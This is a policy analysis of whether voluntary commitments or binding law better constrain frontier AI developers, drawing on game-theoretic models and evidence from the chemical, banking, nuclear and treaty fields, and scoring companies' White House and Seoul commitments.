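A bill can change what companies do even if it never passes. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled a polluter that agrees to a voluntary standard because a law might otherwise follow. In a 1997 paper on the subject, they note that voluntary agreements can also be cheaper, since companies have more freedom in how they comply and officials have less to administer.

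Let *V* be the company's cost of meeting the voluntary standard, *M* the cost of complying with the law, and *z* the probability that the law passes if there is no agreement. The company accepts when

*V* ≤ *zM*.

If a law would cost the company $200 million and has a 50% chance of passing, the company will spend up to $100 million on a voluntary standard. If the chance is 10%, the limit falls to $20 million. The company would accept a $60 million standard in the first case but reject it in the second, even though the standard and the danger are the same.

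The government has a limit as well. It shouldn't accept less protection than it could expect, on average, from pursuing the law. Suppose the law would provide 10 units of protection and the cost of protection rises with its square, so that the last improvements are the most expensive. The two sides can then agree on anything within these ranges:

| Chance of a law | Most the company will spend | Least protection the government should accept | Most protection the company will offer |
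|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $100 million | 5 units | 7.1 units |
| 10% | $20 million | 1 unit | 3.2 units |

In Segerson and Miceli's analysis, bargaining power partly determines which agreement the two sides reach. Either possible agreement is at least as good as risking a vote on the bill, but provides less protection than the law would. A government that is sure it has the votes therefore has little reason to bargain, unless a voluntary agreement would be much cheaper.

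Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argues that governments may turn to voluntary agreements because political opposition has made a tax impossible. Outsiders see a signing ceremony whether or not the government could have legislated, so a voluntary commitment is weak evidence of a strong threat. A promise that costs the company a good deal is better evidence.

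The threat must also last after the company signs. The White House commitments of 2023 were to apply until regulation on the same issues came into force, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Suppose a company accepts a $60 million standard when a law has a 50% chance of passing, and that chance then drops to 10%. The company could save $40 million by dropping the standard, unless the breach revived the bill or badly damaged its reputation.

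When a threatened law would apply to several companies, each would like the others to do the work that keeps it away. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that some firms still have a reason to join a voluntary agreement when the government threatens a tax if the industry misses a shared pollution target. This is less reassuring for frontier AI, because factories that join can cut enough pollution to make up for those that stay out, while careful developers cannot cancel the harm that a careless one causes.

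Perhaps the model's largest omission is that companies can change *z* themselves. If a company spent $5 million on lobbying and cut the chance of the law from 50% to 40%, its expected cost from the law would fall by $20 million. The government would then have to settle for a weaker agreement.

### Threats from agencies

Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, defends regulators' use of threats, by which he means warning letters, official speeches and private meetings that tell an industry how to behave without binding it. He thinks threats suit rapidly changing industries, because a formal rule would write poorly understood facts into law for a long time and doing nothing would leave the public without a say. He finds them much harder to justify in a settled industry. Frontier AI closely fits his description of a rapidly changing industry.

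Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, replies that this is a false choice, because an agency that lacks facts can hold an inquiry, run workshops, or start a rulemaking and stop it later. A threat gives officials power without the procedures that normally check it, and a company may give up something lawful to avoid trouble. Brito also doubts that regulators reliably act in the public interest.

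Part of the dispute concerns one of Wu's own examples. In 2004 Michael Powell, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission, told internet providers in a speech to respect four "Internet Freedoms". The commission then investigated Madison River, a small telephone company accused of blocking internet calls, and the company paid $15,000 to end the case without admitting wrongdoing. In 2008 the commission tried to enforce similar principles against Comcast, a much larger firm. Comcast sued, and in 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission had no authority over the matter. In the threat model, a small company may settle without checking whether *z* is above zero, while a large one can afford to test it in court. The leading AI developers have lawyers and money on Comcast's scale, so an agency's threat against them needs a statute behind it.

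### Keeping a promise when it becomes costly

Others have good reason to rely on a company's promise when breaking it would not pay. Let *B* be the company's gain from a breach, *F* the fine, *d* the chance that someone detects, proves and punishes the breach, and *R* the expected loss of reputation. The company keeps its promise when

*dF* + *R* > *B*.

A purely voluntary commitment has no fine, so compliance depends entirely on *R*. A statute adds *dF*, but this is very little if the fine is small. SB 53 allows a fine of at most $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in in a little over ten minutes.

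Suppose that skipping a month of safety tests would earn a company of this size an extra $250 million, and that it has a 50% chance of being caught and fined. A $1 million fine would cost it $0.5 million on average, so concern for its reputation would still have to provide almost all the deterrence. The break-even fine is $250 million ÷ 0.5, or $500 million, which is 1% of yearly revenue. A fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion, or about 11 days of revenue. Its expected cost would be $750 million, three times the gain. The EU AI Act sets its main fines for large companies as a share of turnover. Since a fine mostly transfers money, a legislature can set it high without much loss to society if companies comply.

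Turnover is still an imperfect measure of temptation. A new developer with $100 million in sales would pay only $3 million at the same rate, even if being first with a powerful model could add billions to its market value. A high minimum fine would help, though it might also deter honest small firms. The formula also omits some effects of a court case. A judgment can make a disputed breach public and certain, which increases *R*, and a court order can block a release. Finally, the formula assumes that executives weigh costs calmly, although a company running out of money may gamble.

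Companies sometimes have reason to want a binding rule. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) analyses a game between a company that builds a general model and a second company that adapts it for a particular use. They share the profit, and each decides how much to spend on safety. Binding minimums for both can raise safety and both companies' profits. A voluntary agreement to spend more fails because the second company chooses last and does better by spending less than it promised. But a weak minimum that applies only to the second company can make the final product less safe than it would be with no rule, because the first company cuts its own spending and leaves the other to reach the minimum.

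### When each company fears that rivals will defect

A company's gain from breaking a promise depends on what its rivals do. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange.

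Let *x* be the chance that a rival keeps its promise. If the rival does, the company gains *g* by keeping its own promise instead of breaking it. If the rival defects, the company loses *e* by being the only one to hold back. Let *P* be the expected penalty for a breach, *dF* + *R*. The company keeps its promise when

*xg* + *P* > (1 − *x*)*e*.

With *g* at $100 million, *e* at $300 million and no penalty, the company must be more than 75% sure that its rival will comply. An expected penalty of $100 million lowers the required confidence to 50%. If the law binds every competitor, the same penalty also gives the company more reason to expect its rival to comply. A penalty on the company alone would only lower the confidence it needs.

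Wildeford describes a harsher situation, the prisoner's dilemma, in which a company gains by cutting corners even when its rivals are careful. Here *g* is negative, and no amount of trust is enough without a penalty. Fudenberg and Koh's model contains both situations. Two firms develop a technology whose disaster risk grows as it advances, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. If another month of work would raise a firm's profits by 2% and carries a 1% chance of disaster, the firm continues whatever its rival does. If the chance of disaster is 3%, the firm prefers to stop if its rival also stops.

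When each firm can see at once that the other has stopped racing, and each knows the other is rational, both stop by the point where the risk outweighs the gain. If it takes each firm long enough to learn that the other has stopped, there are outcomes in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If each firm strongly suspects that the other will never stop, racing to disaster is the only outcome. Faster detection can prevent a pause that would otherwise have happened, because at middling levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

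These results support laws that make safety decisions visible, even with modest fines, once firms fear the risk. The case for such laws is weaker earlier, when each firm still expects to profit from continuing. Fudenberg and Koh also count only the firms' own lost profits as the cost of disaster. If most of the harm would fall on the public, firms will stop later than they should even when they trust each other completely.

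### Writing flexibility into a statute

A heavy penalty makes a promise credible but increases the damage if the law punishes the wrong thing. One answer is to choose carefully between exact rules and broader standards. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more for people to interpret and for courts to apply. A rule is therefore worth writing when it will apply to enough cases.

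Suppose that a detailed rule on testing costs $10 million to write and $0.1 million per use, while a standard requiring "reasonable" testing costs $2 million to write and $0.5 million per use. The rule becomes cheaper after 20 uses. Only a few companies build frontier models, and a specific test may be out of date before it reaches 20 uses, so a standard looks better for choosing tests. A deadline for reporting incidents can be an exact rule. In the waiting model, a standard reduces *A* because updating it takes no new vote.

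Kaplow also points out that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily work out what it requires, but a standard may become clear only after someone has acted. A court's careful judgment after an irreversible accident comes too late. Vague duties also make a breach harder to prove, which lowers *d*. In the earlier example, if the chance of punishment drops from 50% to 10%, the expected cost of a $1.5 billion fine falls from $750 million to $150 million, and skipping the tests for a gain of $250 million becomes profitable again.

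A legislature can recover some of that loss by pairing a broad duty to test reasonably with an exact rule that companies must record their tests and keep the results. The record-keeping rule will go out of date slowly, and it gives a regulator the evidence to prove that a company broke the broader duty.

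## How voluntary and binding rules have worked in other fields

The models don't show how strongly reputation restrains a company in practice or how much a penalty adds. Frontier AI is too new to settle either question, but economists and political scientists have studied both in older fields. Some of the best evidence on voluntary rules comes from the chemical industry. US law requires chemical plants to report their toxic emissions every year, so outsiders can compare companies that made voluntary commitments with companies that didn't.

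### A promise without penalties

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident hurt the reputation of every chemical company, because most of the public did not distinguish between them. In the United States, the share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade body, responded with Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that every member had to adopt.

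*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how little the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme could require of companies. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. One code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could satisfy by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel members but had never expelled one for failing to meet the codes, partly because antitrust law restricts the penalties that competitors may agree to impose on each other. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". An AI company's safety framework gives the company about as much discretion.

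Economists expect a programme like this to go wrong in several ways, which Lenox (2004) reviews in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*. Poor performers may join to hide among better ones (adverse selection), and members may do less once they have joined (moral hazard). Companies that stay out can also benefit from the industry's improved reputation (free riding). Some sociologists are more hopeful, arguing that embarrassment in front of other chief executives, shared values and the exchange of practical knowledge can change companies without any formal penalty.

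To find out who was right, King and Lenox collected emissions reports from 3,606 plants for 1987 to 1996. The plants belonged to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, counting a pound of arsenic 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated each plant's normal yearly emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below that estimate.

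Members tended to be larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than other firms, and they polluted more than was typical for their size and branch. After 1990 they improved more slowly than non-members with similar characteristics. When King and Lenox instead compared each firm with itself over time, the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. Neither method showed any benefit, but because of the second result King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm.

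Toxicity-weighted emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly 50% over the period. The trade association could therefore have truthfully reported large cuts by its members, although they were improving no faster than before the programme began. The association is now the American Chemistry Council, and its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) has the same problem. It reports a 6% cut in hazardous air pollutants since 2017 but has no comparison group.

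### Separating the programme from the firms that join it

King and Lenox could not fully correct for selection. Companies choose whether to join, so members and non-members may already differ in ways that no database records. A simple comparison makes the programme look worse than it is if companies join because they find pollution hard to cut and want help, and better than it is if they already plan to clean up and join for the publicity. Comparing each firm with itself over time removes differences that stay constant, but the result then depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period.

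Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger used a different method, which they explain in an early draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* They looked for instrumental variables, which are facts that affect whether a plant's owner joins but have no direct effect on the plant's own pollution. Suppose that local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, since it must do some of the work anyway, and when Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. New Jersey's politics should not otherwise change emissions in Louisiana. The part of the Louisiana plant's membership that results from pressure in New Jersey is therefore close to random for that plant, and comparing plants on that basis comes closer to an experiment.

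*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) examined Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Plants whose owners took part emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants whose owners did not. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase from membership equaled about four years of average reductions.

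The exact figure is less certain than the direction. The draft, which covered 2,735 plants and measured pollution relative to plant size, showed no change on average and increases of 7–9% in air pollution only in some versions of the calculation. The method also assumes that companies do not carry cleaner techniques from one plant to another, which large firms presumably do at times. But both the draft and the published study contradict the claim that Responsible Care reduced members' pollution in the years before 2002, when the programme required no outside certification.

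Voluntary rules may work better for accidents than for pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, linked membership with fewer accidents, which they say cost the US chemical industry $3 billion to $5 billion a year. This would make sense, because an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while most of the harm from pollution falls on its neighbours. AI companies have a similar mixture of motives. A developer loses customers when its model leaks their data, but it bears little of the damage if a stranger uses the model to attack a hospital.

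From 2005, the association required members to be certified by outsiders. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, reports King's view that successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance, and that they rely on campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members. The checks alone may not achieve much. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, followed 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically significant difference between the change in accidents at members' facilities after certification began and the change at other facilities. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. The result is still a reason not to expect too much from the outside auditors in the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities,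 who have no power to punish.

Frontier AI companies share a reputation, as chemical companies did in 1989, because one company's disaster would probably bring regulation on all of them. King and Lenox, following the economist Mancur Olson, point out that a very large firm such as DuPont may gain so much from the industry's good name that protecting it is worthwhile even if other firms do nothing. Frontier AI has an advantage here because it has half a dozen leading companies instead of 160, so this reasoning should apply to a larger share of them.

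Researchers learned that Responsible Care, a voluntary programme, was failing only because a law required every plant to report its emissions in the same format, whether or not it took part. King and Lenox warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, and frontier AI has no comparable public record. A supporter of self-regulation who wants to prove that it works in AI therefore has a good reason to favour a reporting law.

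### When companies follow through

Some companies keep their promises to police themselves. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to find out which ones complied better after committing to self-regulation. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely when they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a history of poor compliance.

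The finding about competitors fits the model of rivals who each fear that the other will defect, since an inspector who visits every company reassures each one about the others. Close monitoring also works when regulators attach no threat to the promise itself, because they can still enforce the ordinary law. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can make good use of companies' own sense of obligation but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

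Short and Toffel's finding about threats is harder to reconcile with the legislative-threat model, in which the prospect of a law leads companies to sign. One explanation is that the model covers why companies sign, while the study covers what they do afterward. A company that signs to avoid a penalty may get what it wanted as soon as it signs, and so have less reason to follow through. But the threats in the study came from regulators enforcing existing law, which is different from the threat that Congress could revive a bill if companies misbehave. Selection may also explain part of the result, since facilities that volunteered without pressure may have cared more about compliance from the start.

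US regulators watch frontier AI far less closely than they watched air pollution in the 1990s, and companies can refuse federal testing. The weak response from facilities with poor records is also worrying, since a voluntary scheme would have the least effect on the companies that most need to change.

### Treaties with and without enforcement

There is much less evidence comparing binding rules with and without enforcement in the same industry, because courts can nearly always enforce a domestic statute. Enforcement varies much more among treaties. Some allow sanctions or expulsion, while others require only a report every few years.

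*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, is the largest review of what treaties achieve. Steven Hoffman, who led the work for ten years, writes in an article for Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 11 databases and found 224 studies that had tried to measure a treaty's impact among 24,096 records. The team pooled the results of about 82 of these studies, covering 53 treaties, according to an interview with co-author Mathieu Poirier in Nautilus, *Do International Treaties Work?*

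*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what they set out to do. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect overall. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful associations of any treaty, including an increase in child labour, while the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main postwar trade agreement, was associated with a decrease. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

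The team then tested whether the treaties outside trade and finance worked better with enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, or with procedures for complaints, oversight or transparency. Only enforcement was associated with better results. The team concluded that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

This is the strongest general evidence in favour of enforceable rules, but it has limits. To combine studies of subjects as different as fishing and torture, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by the uncertainty around it. A Z-statistic shows how confidently researchers can say an effect exists, but the effect may still be small. Governments may also accept sanctions mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. Enforcement clauses would then be a sign of commitment,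 and adding one to a treaty that nobody means to keep would not help.

Another result is evidence against legal force as the cause of treaties' effects. Studies that measured a treaty's effect from the date of signing found larger effects than studies that measured it from ratification or entry into force. A signature usually creates few legal duties, so a government that changes its behaviour at that point is acting much as it would under soft law. Poirier and Hoffman think that negotiating and signing may influence governments by bringing them into contact with each other. Another possible explanation is that many governments ratify once they already comply, in which case a study that starts at ratification misses most of the change.

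The review therefore supports penalties more clearly than binding form. A treaty without an enforcer is soft law in the wider sense, and most treaties in the review seem to have performed that way. For AI, this applies most directly to agreements between governments. Treaties negotiated by more countries also tended to achieve less, perhaps because they had to accommodate more objections. An agreement among the few countries with frontier developers would have the advantage of fewer parties, but it would lack the easy retaliation of trade treaties, which let a country harmed by a breach raise its own tariffs on the offender.

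A domestic transparency law has two advantages over a transparency clause in a treaty. A prosecutor can punish a company that fails to publish, and customers, investors and journalists can react to what it does publish. The poor results of transparency clauses in treaties are therefore weak evidence against laws like SB 53.

### Soft and hard rules on the same problem

Comparing trade treaties with human rights treaties makes it hard to separate the effect of legal design from the difficulty of the subject. In *Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms*, Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad (2006) kept the subject constant by comparing soft and binding institutions that dealt with the same problem, using the cases of North Sea pollution, air pollution that crosses borders, and fisheries subsidies. In the North Sea case, ministers meeting in London in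 1987 made a political promise to cut the flow of nutrients and toxic substances by about half by 1995. Binding agreements and EU directives on similar pollutants came later.

Governments accepted ambitious goals more easily in the soft institutions, which fits Raustiala's view that states trade legal force against content. But the reasons differ from those emphasised by Lipson and by Abbott and Snidal. Worry about the cost of compliance and the wish to avoid ratification mattered less than expected. Soft institutions succeeded mainly because they could choose which countries took part and which sectors to focus on, so reluctant governments could not hold back the rest.

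Similarly, a few AI companies can agree to a demanding promise on dangerous capabilities while developers of small models stay outside it. A legislature can also exempt those developers by writing a threshold into a statute, so this advantage of soft law is smaller within a country than between countries.

Ambitious soft rules also put pressure on laggards when governments negotiated binding ones, but only if the public cared about the issue and the parties agreed reasonably well about the risks and possible remedies. Public concern about AI is high, but agreement about the risks is much weaker, since some officials see catastrophe as the main danger and others worry more about losing ground to China. Voluntary AI commitments may therefore lead to binding rules more readily on fairly uncontroversial matters, such as incident reporting, than on limits to capability.

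The binding institutions did better at changing behaviour. Skjærseth and colleagues attribute this partly to the intrusive checks that came with hard law and partly to the longer preparation it requires, which helps unless governments weaken the targets along the way. They add that governments can build the same checks into soft institutions. If so, part of hard law's advantage comes from verification rather than legal status.

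Three detailed case studies cannot show how large the advantage is, and it is hard to credit a result to one rule when several rules on the same problem overlap in time. Tveit's *The relative effectiveness of overlapping international institutions* addresses these problems by statistically comparing two rules on air pollution. The first is the 1988 Sofia Protocol, a UN treaty on nitrogen oxides. It binds its members, but it counts as soft here because it manages compliance without enforcing it. The second is an EU directive, which the European Commission can enforce by taking a member state to court.

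The method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in emissions in countries under a rule with the change over the same years in countries outside it. If emissions fell by 30% in the countries under the rule and by 20% elsewhere, the estimated effect is 10 percentage points. This assumes that emissions in the two groups would have followed the same trend without the rule. The EU directive reduced emissions more than the Sofia Protocol did. The protocol appeared to work only because some of its members were also subject to EU law, and their cuts improved the group's overall result. Differences in governments' enthusiasm for regulation also explain part of the result, so enforcement is a likely cause of the directive's success but perhaps not the only one.

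Voluntary commitments on AI are hard to judge for the same reason. The largest developers sell in Europe and operate in California, which both have binding rules. If a company publishes a safety framework in 2026, as it promised at Seoul in 2024, it may be keeping its word, obeying the law or both. Only conduct that no statute requires, or conduct from before the statutes applied, is clear evidence of what a voluntary promise can do.

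### Basel and the regulators behind it

Banks around the world follow capital rules set by a committee that cannot pass laws or fine anyone. Capital is the part of a bank's funding, mostly shareholders' money, that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and bank supervisors from about a dozen rich countries, agreed that international banks should hold capital equal to at least 8% of their assets, with riskier assets counting for more. More than 100 countries eventually adopted the standard.

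The Basel accord was widely followed mainly because the supervisors who agreed to it had the power to carry it out. It was soft law between governments, but each supervisor wrote it into national rules that it could enforce against the banks it licensed. Large countries also controlled access to markets that every international bank needed. The United States and Britain agreed on a common approach in 1987, before the committee had finished, which put pressure on foreign banks in New York and London. Investors then began to treat the 8% capital minimum as a sign of health, so a bank below it had to pay more to borrow, even in countries that had no part in the negotiations.

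Basel also supports the claim that soft law is easy to revise. The committee needed no treaty conference or ratification to issue a second accord in 2004 and a third in 2010, only two years after the worst of the financial crisis. But some countries departed from the text when it suited them. The committee began to publish grades for its members' compliance, and in 2014 it graded the European Union "materially non-compliant" with parts of the third accord, but the EU faced no formal penalty.

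Wide compliance did not make the bank capital rules effective. Banks learned to move risk into assets that the formula treated as safe, such as highly rated mortgage securities, and many banks that collapsed or needed rescue in 2008 had met the minimum capital requirement shortly before. When regulators rely on one number, companies have a reason to improve that number even if the underlying risk stays the same. An AI rule that depended on a particular test score could similarly lead companies to raise the score without making their systems safer.

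AI safety institutes already resemble the Basel Committee in some respects, since they are expert bodies from a few countries that can agree on methods without a treaty. But a bank supervisor can withdraw a licence in its own country, while an institute such as CAISI can only ask a company to cooperate. If the institutes agreed on a common testing standard, their governments would need statutes, or regulators who already had the authority, to apply it to a company that refused.

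### Nuclear operators and their peers

US nuclear operators went further than the chemical companies and let their competitors inspect them. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and later that year the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years, watch how people work and give a grade. INPO keeps its reports confidential but announces the grades at a meeting of the industry's chief executives, so executives whose plants do badly have to face peers who know their grades.

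Joseph Rees, who wrote the main study of INPO, judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox draw on his work to explain why INPO outperformed Responsible Care. The nuclear industry had fewer companies, and regulation limited competition between them. The industry also had the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors and can close them. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant. Both times the commission then made its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

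Financial incentives reinforced the pressure. INPO's grades affect what an operator pays to insure its plant. A federal statute, the Price-Anderson Act, also makes every operator contribute if an accident at any plant causes more damage than that plant's own insurance covers. Besides sharing a reputation with the other operators, each company therefore has a direct financial interest in how carefully they run their reactors.

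The evidence on INPO's results is weaker than the evidence on Responsible Care. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer in the 1980s and 1990s, but the commission had also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Every operator had joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this is a general problem in concentrated industries, where almost all firms adopt a programme at once. Researchers will have the same difficulty measuring the effect of an AI programme that every leading company joins. Peer review has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid, despite years of visits by INPO and the commission.

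The table compares frontier AI with the three self-regulation schemes. The entries for AI are judgements about the position in late 2026.

| Condition | Responsible Care | Basel accords | INPO | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 130 firms in 1990 | Supervisors from about a dozen countries in 1988 | Every US nuclear operator | About half a dozen leading companies |
| Shared exposure | Public reputation | Bank failures that spread across borders | Reputation and a legal duty to share accident costs | Public reputation |
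| Rivalry | Strong | Strong between banks, weaker between supervisors | Weak, because most utilities had local monopolies | Very strong |
| Evidence outsiders can check | Emissions reports that the law requires | Capital ratios in audited accounts | Shutdowns and other plant data | Some reports that laws require, and tests that companies often choose |
| Power to punish | Expulsion, which the association never used | National regulators | A commission that can close plants | EU and state authorities in limited areas; no US federal licensing body |

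The lack of competition between utilities may be the hardest condition to reproduce in AI. A utility in Ohio lost nothing by showing a utility in Georgia how to run a safer control room, because they had different customers. AI companies sell to the same customers, and an inspector from a rival could learn how a model works as well as how safely the company runs it. A peer-review body for AI would probably need its own inspectors, with strict limits on what they could tell the members.

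Governments could supply some of the other conditions without writing detailed safety rules. A legislature could make frontier developers share the cost of a large accident, as the Price-Anderson Act does for nuclear operators, which would give insurers a reason to ask for inspections. The legislature could also create a regulator that can suspend a model, and let it rely mostly on the industry's own reviews.

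The industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been planning would start without most of this support. It could expel or publicly criticise a member that ignored its findings. If the member had also broken its own published safety framework, the body could go to California's attorney general. It could not do what INPO did, because no federal agency issues licences for frontier models and so none could revoke one.

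## Whether AI companies keep their voluntary commitments

Companies, governments and campaign groups had written much soft law on AI before anyone tried to govern frontier models with it. In the Arizona State University database of 634 programmes, about 90% date from 2017 to 2019, and the most common themes are education and lost jobs, transparency, and ethics. About 30% of the programmes mention a means of enforcement or implementation. In their Brookings article, Gutierrez and Marchant sort these means by whether they use an organisation's own resources or those of third parties, and by whether they consist of tools, such as committees and indicators, or of people with assigned duties. They expect a programme to work only if the participants have their own reasons to carry it out.

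The database lists what organisations published, so it can't show whether they followed it. The first thorough check of whether AI companies kept their promises covers those they made to the White House in 2023.

### Scoring the 2023 promises

Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. They made eight commitments:

- test models for dangerous abilities, using both staff and outsiders
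- share information about risks with governments and other companies
- protect unreleased model weights from theft
- reward outsiders who report weaknesses
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- report publicly what models can and cannot do
- research risks to society
- use AI on large problems such as climate change and cancer

The July commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, while the September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

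In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues at Brown, Harvard and Stanford scored all 16 companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a phrase taken word for word from the text. A company got one point for an indicator only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the phrase describes. The team stopped collecting documents at the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team settled disagreements.

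| Company | Score | Signed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | July 2023 |
| Anthropic | 80% | July 2023 |
| Google | 77% | July 2023 |
| Microsoft | 73% | July 2023 |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% each | July 2023 |
| IBM | 53% | September 2023 |
| Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% each | September 2023 |
| Cohere | 43% | September 2023 |
| Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% each | September 2023 |
| Inflection | 37% | July 2023 |
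| Apple | 13% | July 2024 |

The 16 companies averaged 53%. (The paper's text gives Adobe 36.7%, but its averages are correct only with the 50% in its table.) The July 2023 group averaged 69% and the September group 44.6%. Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra two months explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, and suggest that the promises suited the first group's existing business better. Scores differ more clearly by membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Its six members had the six highest scores and averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Inflection, the one early signatory outside the forum, scored about the same as the weakest of the September group. Signing early therefore seems to matter much less than being a large frontier developer with a safety staff and something to publish.

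Companies found some commitments easier to keep than others. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise the models. The commitment to mark AI-generated sound and images scored 92%, but many companies got full marks because they made no models that generate either. The eight that did averaged 84%, still the best result on any commitment. The commitment to reward outsiders who report weaknesses scored 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

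Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Eleven scored zero, and the best, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, got two points out of three. The average is 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results section, but only the lower figure fits the companies' scores. Weights are the part of a frontier model that a thief or a hostile government would most want, so this failure looks like the most worrying.

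The security score may be the least reliable, because companies have good reason to keep their security arrangements secret. Only the commitment on public reporting required signatories to publish anything. A zero therefore means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, and the company may have done the work in private. They reply that each of the three security indicators was met publicly by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

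A company could also score a point without fully keeping its promise. Meta earned its point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. The scorers gave credit for any constructive step because the White House had never said what would count as enough. Even careful scorers sometimes disagreed about whether a company had kept a promise. They agreed on 75.6% of their first scores, about midway between full agreement and the roughly 50% expected by chance, given that about half of all the final scores were ones.

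The study also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. A company that already tested its models before July 2023 scores a point for continuing. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made the same objection to high rates of compliance with treaties. Here, only the companies have the records needed to answer it. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories of future commitments report within six months what they did to meet each one, especially what they would not have done otherwise.

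### Seoul and the safety frameworks

The next set of promises, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, was easier to check. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, and four joined later. Besides the large American developers, the signatories included Mistral in France, Samsung in South Korea and Zhipu AI in China. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set out the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below them.

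By late 2025, many months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks, according to a count by Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates companies' risk management. These include nearly all the developers that matter most for frontier risk. Elon Musk's xAI published only a draft in time for the Paris summit, promised a final version within three months and took about six. Nobody had the power to penalise the companies that were late or never published.

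Stelling and colleagues also graded the contents of the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures kill people. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Nearly all the frameworks lacked a numerical limit on acceptable risk, a stated capability at which the company would pause development, and a systematic search for unknown dangers. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, gave no company more than a C+ in its safety index of December 2025.

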